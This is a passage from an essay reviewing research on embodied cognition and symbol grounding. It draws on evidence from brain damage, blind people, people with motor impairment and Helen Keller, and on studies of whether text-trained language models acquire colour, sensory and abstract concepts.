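Researchers can test whether activity in a motor area contributes to understanding by studying people in whom that area is impaired. If "kick" gets part of its meaning from the leg area, people with damage there should find the word harder to understand. If Mahon and Caramazza are right, they should still understand it as well as before, just as someone with a dry mouth still knows what a lemon is.

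The results fall between these predictions. Damage to hearing areas can impair knowledge of sounds, and some people with motor neurone disease or Parkinson's disease have trouble with words for actions. But people with damaged motor areas more often still understand these words, and reviewers of this research found that any problems tend to be subtle.

In one study, people with Parkinson's disease had difficulty with sentences about literal actions and with idioms based on actions, but they understood abstract sentences and less conventional action metaphors as well as healthy people of their age. The study found no evidence that abstract meanings depend on the motor system, but it isn't a complete test because Parkinson's disrupts the control of movement without destroying the motor areas.

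Researchers can also use magnetic pulses to briefly disturb a small area of a healthy brain. When Pulvermüller and colleagues weakly stimulated the area that controls the arm, they changed how quickly people recognised arm words, and stimulating the leg area did the same for leg words. This is evidence that motor activity makes some difference to how people process words. But the task was only to tell real words from invented ones, and a change in speed doesn't show that people lost any of the words' meaning.

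Evidence from brain damage favours a link between how people process time and space. According to *Does the Level of Temporal Demand Affect Activation of the Mental Timeline?*, patients who can't attend to things on one side of space often have similar trouble processing time. But a stroke that harms one ability may also harm others that rely on nearby brain areas, as Kean and colleagues argued about reasoning in people with aphasia.

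Damage elsewhere harms concepts much more. Semantic dementia, which destroys general knowledge, mainly affects the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. One patient had trouble naming pictures of an eagle and an ostrich but could still name a chicken, a duck and a swan. As her illness progressed, she could name fewer of the birds, but she could still say that most of them were birds or animals. Patients like her usually lose the same knowledge whether they see a thing, hear it or read its name.

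Many researchers conclude that the brain has one or more hubs not tied to any particular sense, connected by "spokes" to areas for sight, sound and movement. The spokes fit Barsalou's theory, but the hub looks like the amodal store he thought unnecessary. It is hard to show that a hub is amodal, because damage to an area that merges information from every sense would also disrupt knowledge from all of them at once.

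### Why abstract concepts cause three different problems

The philosopher Guy Dove argues that people who ask whether embodied theories can handle abstract concepts mix up three problems, which he calls generalization, flexibility and disembodiment.

Generalization is the problem of covering many different things with one concept. A simulation of a dog can resemble most dogs, but mammals such as whales, bats and mice have no single look or feel in common. The patient with semantic dementia kept "bird" after losing "eagle", so the general concept can't simply have been a collection of the particular ones.

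Readers use their senses flexibly, drawing on them for a word in one sentence and hardly at all for the same word in another. Researchers scanned people who read sentences such as "The daughter grasped the flowers" and "The public grasped the idea". The more familiar the sentence, the less active were the brain areas for movement and for seeing motion. A new metaphor may prompt a simulation that a familiar one doesn't, yet readers understand both. An embodied theory has to explain how readers still understand a metaphor once the simulation fades.

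The problem of disembodiment arises for concepts like "odd number" and "justice", where there seems to be nothing to sense. "Mammal" is very general, but it doesn't raise this problem because people can touch mammals.

Abstract words are common in everyday speech. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter calculated a 73% chance that a five-word utterance contains a word at least as abstract as "idea". A theory of meaning that works only for physical actions, such as kicking and licking, would therefore leave out much of what people say.

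### Feelings, other people and words

Conceptual metaphor may explain part of what is missing, but it doesn't help much with words like "mammal", "chance" and "maybe". Other researchers have looked for sources of meaning besides sight, sound and movement.

Gabriella Vigliocco and her colleagues propose that emotion helps ground abstract concepts. People usually recognise concrete words faster than abstract ones, but when the researchers compared words that were equally familiar, equally easy to picture and similar in other ways, people recognised the abstract words faster. The researchers think this is because abstract words tend to carry more feeling, which helps people recognise them. The proposal fits "grief" and "freedom" well, but it explains little about "odd number" and doesn't explain how people group whales with mice as mammals.

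Anna Borghi and her colleagues emphasise the role of other people in learning abstract concepts. A parent can teach "dog" by pointing, but a child learns "fair" through years of argument about turns, shares and excuses. These situations have little in common except what people say about them. On this account, adults rely more on their memory of language when they think about fairness than about dogs. Barsalou later proposed that understanding draws on words as well as simulations.

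Several findings support a larger role for language in abstract concepts. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, people became less accurate at recognising abstract words. Disrupting part of the right temporal lobe affected concrete words instead. Trott describes a computer model that used text and pictures to predict which words people consider similar in meaning. It did best when it relied mainly on pictures for concrete words and on text for abstract ones.

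Supporters of embodiment can argue that inner speech is also sensory, because people hear the words in their heads or half-pronounce them. That may be true, but the sound of the word "justice" has nothing to do with justice, so a person who thinks with that sound is using an arbitrary symbol, much as amodal theorists said.

The language account also has difficulty explaining why Kean and colleagues' two patients with profound aphasia could still work out rules for lists of numbers, which is abstract thinking by most standards. Language may therefore help people learn to think abstractly but be unnecessary afterwards, just as a child uses fingers to learn to add and later adds without them.

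Dove concludes that three problems may need more than one solution. Emotion might supply part of the meaning of "grief", and spoken argument much of the meaning of "fair", while a hub that combines the senses could explain "mammal". This pluralism fits the mixed evidence better than any single account, but it could be made to fit any result unless its supporters say in advance which source matters for which concept. Some have made a testable prediction, that text should matter more as words become more abstract, and it held in the model Trott describes.

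### From how adults think to what a mind needs

The adult experiments count against the strong view that people must re-enact movement at that moment to understand an abstract sentence. Walking didn't alter judgements about time, and patients with a movement disorder struggled with literal sentences but not abstract ones. Trott similarly finds considerable evidence in the wider research that simulation happens, but less evidence that understanding requires it.

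A mind might still need senses even if its concepts are amodal. An amodal concept is stored in a format that isn't sensory or motor, but it can still be grounded, because grounding depends on what connects the concept with the world. Harnad's castaway, for example, could learn to recognise poisonous mushrooms by falling ill and then store what he had learned in a code with no trace of taste or colour. His concept would be amodal and fully grounded. Mahon and Caramazza could therefore be right about adults, but that wouldn't support the view that words alone are enough for grounding.

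Even if Barsalou is right that human beings think partly by re-enacting perception, a critic of the Turing test would still have to argue that every other thinker must do the same. Körner and colleagues report a difference even among humans, with right-handers tending to associate good things with the right side of space and left-handers with the left. Both groups still mean the same thing by "good", so in this case the body affects what people associate with a concept but not the concept itself.

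People seem to get much of their abstract meaning from language, and this finding matters most for a system with only words because such a system could have access to that part. But people combine what they get from language with what they already know about physical things such as dogs, cups and mushrooms, so experiments on adults can't show whether the part from language would mean anything by itself. Every participant has decades of experience of sensing and moving, which a magnetic pulse or a treadmill can't remove. To find out how lacking some of that experience affects a concept, researchers have to study people who never had it.

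## What do people who lack a sense or cannot move understand?

Someone born blind has never seen anything, so researchers can ask whether a concept that seems to depend on sight is missing too.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: re-enacting an experience may be necessary for understanding a word, useful but not necessary, or neither. One person who has the concept without the experience shows that the experience isn't necessary. But that person may have found an unusual way to understand the word, so the case can't show that the experience doesn't help other people. A failure to understand a word is harder to interpret, because a condition that removes a sense or stops a child from moving often does other harm too.

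### A blind child who could look

In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, Landau and Gleitman (1984) describe three children, blind from birth, whom they followed from about 18 months to five years. The children often didn't know what was going on around them, and conversations confused them badly. Yet after a mild delay their speech developed normally, and they began to use words like "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children do.

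To find out what these words meant to them, Landau and Gleitman tested one of the blind children at age three, along with four sighted children in blindfolds. When the sighted children heard "Look at the table", they turned their covered eyes towards it, even when told to look with their hands. The blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. When told to touch it, she only tapped or banged it. When told "Touch the table but don't look at it", she banged the table, and explored its surfaces only once she had permission to look.

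For her, looking meant exploring something with her main sense to find out what it was. She also understood that other people look at things differently. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers and hid an object by standing in front of it.

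*A blind child's meaning for look* reports the same behaviour in a totally blind three-year-old boy, though one child is a very small sample. He explored objects with his hands when told to look at them, and responded differently to "touch", "listen" and "taste".

Landau and Gleitman then searched 15 hours of video for clues that could have taught the girl these meanings. Her mother tended to say "look" when something was within the girl's reach, but she also used almost every other common verb at those times. The grammar of her sentences was more informative. She said "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". She said that someone gave the book to Mary, but not that someone saw the book to Mary. These patterns, together with whether an object was nearby, were enough to distinguish all the mother's common verbs.

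The analysis shows that the clues were available, but not that the girl used them. If she did, she learned part of what she knew about seeing from how words combine, and the rest from exploring things with her hands. She already knew what it was like to find out about a table, and only had to learn which word went with that experience.

### Colour as an abstract concept

People can examine a shirt by touch instead of sight, but they cannot feel, hear or smell that it is red. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, points out that colour is therefore an abstract idea for people born blind. Alfonso Caramazza similarly said in the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way everyone learns about quarks or justice, from what other people say. Their knowledge of colour is therefore a good test of whether someone can understand a thing without sensing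 it.

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought that blind people could not understand color. A blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but suppose that yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested Locke's claim in several ways.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table shows how closely the sortings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

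| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Sighted people put polar bears with swans and sheep, and pigs with flamingos. The blind group formed no such colour piles.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best, but they didn't. Sighted participants labelled the piles they had sorted by colour in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and vague.

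The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the others, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same method sometimes made blind participants more accurate than sighted ones. They were more likely to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

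Bedny's group next asked whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. About 20 blind and 20 sighted people judged how likely it was that two things of the same kind, such as two bananas or two cars, would be the same colour. Both groups expected natural things to match more often than cars. They also expected stop signs to match, because their colour matters to their function. With real objects, the blind group distinguished somewhat less between natural things and things like cars. This difference disappeared when the researchers described imaginary objects from a remote island, whose colours nobody could have memorised.

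In one comparison, all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant who thought polar bears were black sensibly explained that this would help them absorb heat. Bedny says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected.

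Hauptman, Keil and colleagues later extended the finding to things people make. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, they asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects would have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for the object whose purpose would benefit from them. Individual blind participants' answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. When explaining their answers about the fairy-tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, and a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention. A language model with no senses gave similar but not identical estimates.

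This is reasoning about an invisible property from purposes and causes, which is much of what people do with concepts like "fair" or "valuable". But colour seems to matter less in blind people's thinking. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which blind people tended to ignore colour when they judged how similar two things were, even if they knew that bananas are yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

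Locke's own view suggests a possible reply. He thought a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because he had felt shapes before, but not its colour. That matches the card sorting, in which blind people did best on shape and worst on colour. Kim and colleagues admit they can't rule this explanation out entirely, but they answer that blind people do learn a good deal about colour, including that red is closer to orange than to blue. Locke's reply may explain why blind people find particular colours hard to remember, but it doesn't explain how they can reason so well about colours on an imaginary island.

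### Where the brain keeps its knowledge of colour

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men, Bi and colleagues (2020) studied where the brain stores knowledge of objects' colours, such as that roses are red, in sighted people and in people blind from birth or soon after. In both groups, they found this knowledge in the activity of the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, an area towards the front of the side of the brain. In sighted people, they also found it in visual areas. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, identify the visual site as the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and say that it relies on experience of seeing colours.

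A sighted person therefore seems to know that roses are red in two forms, one that comes from seeing and one that doesn't. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* attributes the second form to language. In sighted people, the same temporal area responds more to abstract words than to concrete ones. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* similarly found that ideas like "rainbow", which a blind person can't perceive, drew on an outer part of the anterior temporal lobe that also handles "freedom". An inner part responded more to things the person could perceive through some sense.

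Barsalou's theory can explain the visual store, but it less easily explains the store that blind and sighted people share. He could appeal to inner speech, but that explains "red" no better than it explains "justice". The two stores also may not be independent. According to *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, the colour knowledge in the visual areas depends on those areas' connection with the language system.

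We can't tell from the location of the shared store where its contents get their meaning. Blind people can connect the word "red" with plenty of other knowledge, including that red is the colour of roses, which they can smell, and of fire, which they can feel.

### Understanding movements one can't make

*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that in earlier experiments, people born without arms recognised and understood hand actions as quickly and accurately as anyone else, and used very similar brain networks. They couldn't have done this by silently imitating the movements, which is how people recognise actions according to a motor theory of understanding. In the paper's own study, two people whose faces had been paralysed since birth recognised facial expressions efficiently. These two may have developed unusually good visual skills to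 compensate, but they show that recognition without imitation is possible.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without arms again recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people, but this time they did worse when the actions were harder to make out. Silent imitation may therefore help when the view is poor without being needed for ordinary recognition.

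These experiments concern physical actions, so they bear on abstract ideas only indirectly. If a person born without hands can understand what it means to grasp a cup, hands can hardly be necessary for understanding an abstract idea. However, people born without arms still move, and many of them pick things up with their feet, so the experiments don't show that people can understand actions without any experience of movement.

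Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a closer human equivalent of the kittens that rode on the carousel. This genetic disease destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. In type 1, the weakness begins in the first six months and prevents children from sitting up by themselves. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies of young children with the disease who had never moved about on their own. These children could still form rich representations of space and talk about it well. This is evidence against the claim that a child must crawl or walk to understand spatial relations, which Lakoff and Núñez treat as the raw material for logic.

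Language can also develop without much movement. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* describes Italian infants with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, a disease that eventually prevents clear speech. At eight months, 81% of them had normal early comprehension. This is a modest result, because infants understand very few words at that age, but the review also says that the disease usually leaves intelligence unaffected. Children with cerebral palsy often do much worse. In one group of patients aged 2 to 18, about 36% understood no communication at all. But cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, which can harm language directly, so these results can't isolate the effect of limited movement.

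Some evidence points the other way. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* links better hand skills with better cognitive development in children treated for type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, though having a milder case of the disease could improve both. In *Neuromuscular Diseases Affect Number Representation and Processing*, Schmidt, Felisatti and colleagues (2021) studied children with spinal muscular atrophy, who never explore on their own, and children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who can at first but later lose the ability. They conclude that these diseases affect how children think about numbers. If other researchers confirm this, it would fit the idea that using their fingers and taking steps helps children learn arithmetic. However, the study was exploratory, and a child can be slower with numbers and still understand them.

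Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also warn that these children's brains may develop differently from other children's, so we can't infer from their success how much movement contributes to typical development. This is a good reason not to dismiss crawling as useless, but it doesn't support the claim that crawling is necessary.

### What Helen Keller had to work with

Turing cited Helen Keller to show that education needs only two-way communication. Her own account gives touch and movement a much larger role.

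Keller was just beginning to talk when illness left her deaf and blind, as The New York Review of Books notes. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalls that she kept one word from that time, "wah-wah" for water. During the five years before her teacher came, she felt her way along the garden hedges and found the first violets by their smell. She also invented signs. When she wanted bread, she acted out slicing and buttering it. She therefore had categories, wishes and some idea that other people could understand her before anyone taught her language.

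Keller's teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her palm. Keller learned to copy the movements without realising that they were names. She understood this at a water pump, when Sullivan held one of her hands under the stream and spelled "water" into the other. This is very close to what Harnad describes, since Keller connected a symbol with something she could already recognise by touch.

Abstract words took longer. Keller asked whether love was the scent of flowers or the warmth of the sun, and was puzzled that Sullivan couldn't show it to her. Soon afterwards, she kept making mistakes while threading beads in a pattern. As she concentrated on what to do next, Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "think". Keller realised that the word named what was going on in her head, and she called this her first conscious grasp of an abstract idea. She got the idea by attending to her own mental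 activity, much as Barsalou suggests people do with truth, and nothing she touched or smelled resembled thinking. But she was handling beads at the time, and she received the word through touch.

Keller makes a stronger claim for language in *Before the Soul Dawn*, a chapter of *The World I Live In* (1908). Before Sullivan came, she writes, "I did not know that I am", and she had neither will nor intellect. This is hard to reconcile with her signs for bread. She was also describing early childhood some twenty years later, in words she had learned since. Nautilus' *My Personal Hero Helen Keller* argues from her other writing that her mind was wide awake before the episode at the pump. She was already thinking before she learned language, though language clearly changed her life.

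Nobody can tell how much she owed to what she had seen and heard before her illness.

### Needing one sense and needing any sense

Blind people understand abstract ideas, Keller did so with neither sight nor hearing, and children who have never crawled or walked can understand space. Understanding therefore doesn't depend on any particular one of these abilities. But every person in these studies had a body and at least one working sense, so the studies leave open whether a mind with no body and no senses could understand such things.

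Defenders of embodiment can therefore reply that other senses compensate, and there is good evidence that they do. *Verbal definitions of familiar objects in blind children* (2023) reports that blind children's definitions reflect their own perceptual experience, which comes mainly from touch and hearing. Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 people blind from early in life and 17 sighted people to rate how strongly words brought each sense to mind, and found that touch partly made up for vision. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, blind adults searched by touch for the odd shape out. They tended to have the most trouble with the shapes that sighted adults find hard by eye, so touch and sight seem to lead people to much the same geometry.

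The reply works well for geometry and for looking, but colour is a problem for it. Locke told of a blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers whether blind people might translate visual ideas into other senses this way. The sound of a trumpet could convey that scarlet is intense, but not that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, which people have to work out from what stop signs are for.

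If touch can replace sight, as this reply implies, the concept doesn't depend on the particular sensations through which someone learned it, because those are quite different for the eye and the hand. Both senses provide information about how things are arranged and what they do. A defender of embodiment must then explain why that information has to come through a sense organ, given that blind people get much of what they know about colour through language.

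Harnad offers such a reason in his reply about blind people, where he says that their other senses let them understand what they hear about colour. Nothing in these studies contradicts him, but no study of people could test his claim fully, because someone who had never had any sense could not receive the questions.

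## Can a system trained mostly on text acquire these concepts?

A language model can answer a researcher's questions, which a person without any senses could not do. It is an imperfect stand-in for such a person because developers train it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and often on images too. But some models have learned from text alone, and researchers can inspect the numbers inside them as well as their answers.

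### How a colour wheel can come out of word counts

To predict text well, a model has to learn which words tend to appear together, and this depends partly on what the world is like. For example, people write about red and orange sunsets more often than red and green ones because sunsets are more often red and orange.

In an invented example, six colour words are arranged around the colour wheel: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, and back to red. How often two of them appear near each other depends only on how many steps apart they are. If *r* is how many times more often two words appear together than they would by chance, the score 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) is positive when they appear together more often than chance, zero when they appear together exactly as often, and negative when they appear together less often.

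| Steps apart | Example | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red and red | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | red and orange | 5/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | red and yellow | 3/5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | red and green | 1/3 | −1 |

A word embedding model, such as Word2Vec, adjusts each word's list of numbers until multiplying two words' lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives roughly the score for that pair. Here two numbers per word are enough:

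- red (1, 0), orange (0.5, 0.87), yellow (−0.5, 0.87)
- green (−1, 0), blue (−0.5, −0.87), purple (0.5, −0.87)

For orange and yellow, the sum is (0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is about 0.5, as the table requires. The six pairs of numbers form a circle when plotted on a graph, with the colours in the right order, so the program has found the colour wheel without any visual input.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that whenever the score depends only on distance around a loop, the words' lists also trace a loop. They found the predicted circle for the months of the year, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models, and they name the colour wheel as another case. The circle of months remained even when they deleted every sentence that mentioned two months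 together, because many other words, such as "snow" and "harvest", also vary with the time of year.

But the six pairs of numbers don't show which point is which colour. If someone turned the wheel by one step, so that "red" stood for orange and "orange" for yellow, every score would stay the same. Counting mirror images, twelve arrangements fit the scores equally well. Real text offers more clues, since people call blood red and lemons yellow, but "blood" and "lemon" are words too. This is Harnad's dictionary problem again, although the learner now knows how the colours are arranged relative to one another and only needs to find out which point is which colour.

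### Tests with colours, directions and tones

The shades that real colour words name are not evenly spaced. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared three text-only models, including Google's BERT, with human colour vision. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 coloured chips to work out the typical shade for each of 18 common colour words. They then placed these shades in a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. For each model, they averaged the numbers it produced for a colour word across sentences.

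Words that the models treated as similar tended to name colours that look similar, but the match was modest. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, BERT scored 0.26 at best, and a simple count of neighbouring words scored 0.17. The models got the broad groups right, with violet near purple and far from olive, but not the order within each group. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

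Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, came closer to testing whether a model can work out which way up to hold the map. They gave the text-only models GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was in the top right corner, the answer was "northeast". The models saw examples of some directions, such as north and east, and then had to name others, such as south and west. For colours, the examples were numerical codes for mixtures of red, green and blue light. The models saw mostly reds and then had to name blues.

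A model might have memorised such codes from web pages. To rule this out, the researchers also rotated each world, so that "north" might now mean east. A model that understands how directions relate can still work out where "south" is, while one that has memorised a chart will get it wrong. In a third version, the researchers assigned the names at random, which left no relations to use. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right.

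| | True world | Rotated world | Random names | Guessing among the possible words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it wasn't relying on memory. Its top answer was still wrong most of the time, but one of its top three was right for at least 60% of the directions. The GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing.

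Given only a few examples, GPT-3 could place other words from the same family at least some of the time. This supports the idea of teaching a model the words first and grounding them later, which Harnad rejected. But the grids were text, so GPT-3 was connecting words with other symbols rather than with an actual landscape.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours, tones or tastes are, and compared the answers with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted them. The models received only written descriptions, such as a code for a colour. The highest correlations between the models' answers and the human data were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of different instruments.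 Members of the team had only recently collected the pitch and consonant data, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. On those two tests, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as one half of the people agreed with the other half.

GPT-4 also rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. When asked in Russian, it divided blue into a lighter and a darker colour, as Russian speakers do. But it explained its tone ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios, so it may have been applying music theory from textbooks, as a deaf student of acoustics could. Rating loudness requires even less knowledge, because anyone can see which decibel figures are close together. The models did worse on taste and the sounds of instruments, where no simple formula gives the answer.

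Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked inside small open models instead of asking them for ratings. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers from the one before. In the middle layers, colour codes were arranged in a circle, tones in an arc, and emotion words from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to excited. Most of these patterns faded before the last layer, though the emotion pattern lasted longer. The resemblance to human perception therefore appears inside the models as well as in their answers. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar arrangement isn't evidence that the models perceive anything as people do.

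### What models know about human experience

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much broader vocabulary, from "flower" to "justice". They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the instructions that earlier researchers had given to thousands of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is, and how easy it is to imagine, without mentioning a particular sense or body part. Six measured how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measured how much they experience it by moving the feet, hands, mouth, head or torso.

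People disagree about such matters, so the researchers used that disagreement as the standard. They tested whether a model's ratings differed from a person's more than another person's ratings would. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of a larger difference.

| Model | Trained on | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
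| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models matched people on some of the general scales and none of the bodily ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may have been so hard for the models because people seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or because this knowledge depends more on having a body. Training on more descriptions of movement should help if the first reason is right, but shouldn't help much if the second is.

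GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy things are to imagine.

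GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 may not come from training on images, because the two models differ in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that the improvement was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, and they credit better training on text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than GPT-4o, a newer model that handles images and sound as well as text. A convincing test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. The human ratings are also public, so a model's training data may include some of them. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) gives both problems as reasons to use simple word embeddings instead of large models for such tests.

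These results suggest that text conveys much less about bodily experience than about whether something is pleasant or exciting. They are weaker evidence against the models' grasp of abstract concepts. One scale, in effect, measures how much people experience justice with their torso. A model could get that badly wrong and still recognise a rigged trial, just as some blind participants didn't know that polar bears are white but could reason well about colour. If a model had to build its abstract knowledge on bodily knowledge, weak bodily knowledge should have weakened its abstract knowledge too, but GPT-3.5 fell short of people on every bodily scale and still matched them on four of the seven general ones.

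*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a different sort of gap by testing 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one task, the models listed four things they associated with an abstract noun. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and purely verbal associations. They then checked whether the models used each kind for the same words as people did.

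The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with 235 abstract words, gave almost the same result, and larger models were no better than smaller ones.

Yet the same models did well when asked to rate how strongly words relate to colour, emotion, morality and eleven other qualities. The best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people, and larger models scored higher. On the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating words and 32% when listing what came to mind.

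The models can report how people connect abstract words with experience, but those connections seldom shape what they write unprompted. Style may explain part of this, because developers train chatbots to give tidy, explanatory answers. Models that hadn't yet had that training answered somewhat more like people, though Chlapanis and colleagues caution that these models needed worked examples to do the task, which may have influenced their answers.

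The study is good evidence that models don't call up abstract ideas the way people do. To show that models lack these ideas, a critic would need further evidence, such as cases where a model reasons badly about justice because it leaves out how people feel.

### Where a model's words might get their meaning

Harnad could accept all these results and still say that the words mean nothing to the model, and whether he is right depends on what meaning requires.

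Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. In their example, a postage stamp could be made of glass, be bigger than a house or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp if someone paid for it to have a letter delivered. Similarly, most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration can't say what force ultimately is, but the equation means something to them. If they are right, a model that connects "stamp" with payment, letters and delivery in the right ways has at least part of the concept.

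This theory works best for the words that are hardest to ground in the senses. Nobody can point at justice, so a model's inability to do so can hardly be what stops it from understanding the concept. Colours are more difficult, because rotating the colour wheel would change which colour each word refers to but leave the relations between the colours the same. Piantadosi and Hill accept that a word's connection to a thing can be part of a concept and matters more for some concepts than for others. On their view, a model could lack an important part of "red" but very little of "prime number".

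The theory also makes the listing experiment more troubling. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, and models relate "art" to other words where people relate it to feelings, then models and people don't mean quite the same thing by "art". Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models have some of the meaning and may gain more.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen rely on the language community instead. Someone who half remembers hearing about Hypatia and thinks she was a Roman general still has a false belief about Hypatia, because the name was passed down through a chain of speakers from people who knew her. A language model learns from text written by people in such chains, so its words may refer to things in the same way. This would solve the problem of the turned wheel, because "red" in a model's output would refer to red by virtue of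 how English speakers use the word.

But if reference is this easy to acquire, it doesn't show much understanding. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms and ask someone to point one out. Inherited reference could make a model's sentences true or false of the real world, but it wouldn't show whether the model can sort the things it mentions and reason about them. The theory also has to explain what it takes to join the chain, since a parrot that repeats "Hypatia" presumably hasn't joined it.

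*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five things that people call grounding: a word's connection with what it refers to, with the user's senses and movements, with other words, with what two speakers jointly take for granted, and with a body of knowledge. The paper argues that only the first determines whether a model's output is about the world. The right causal history could supply that connection. On theories that appeal to such a history, an inner state is about rain if it carries information about rain and a process such as evolution or training shaped it to do so.

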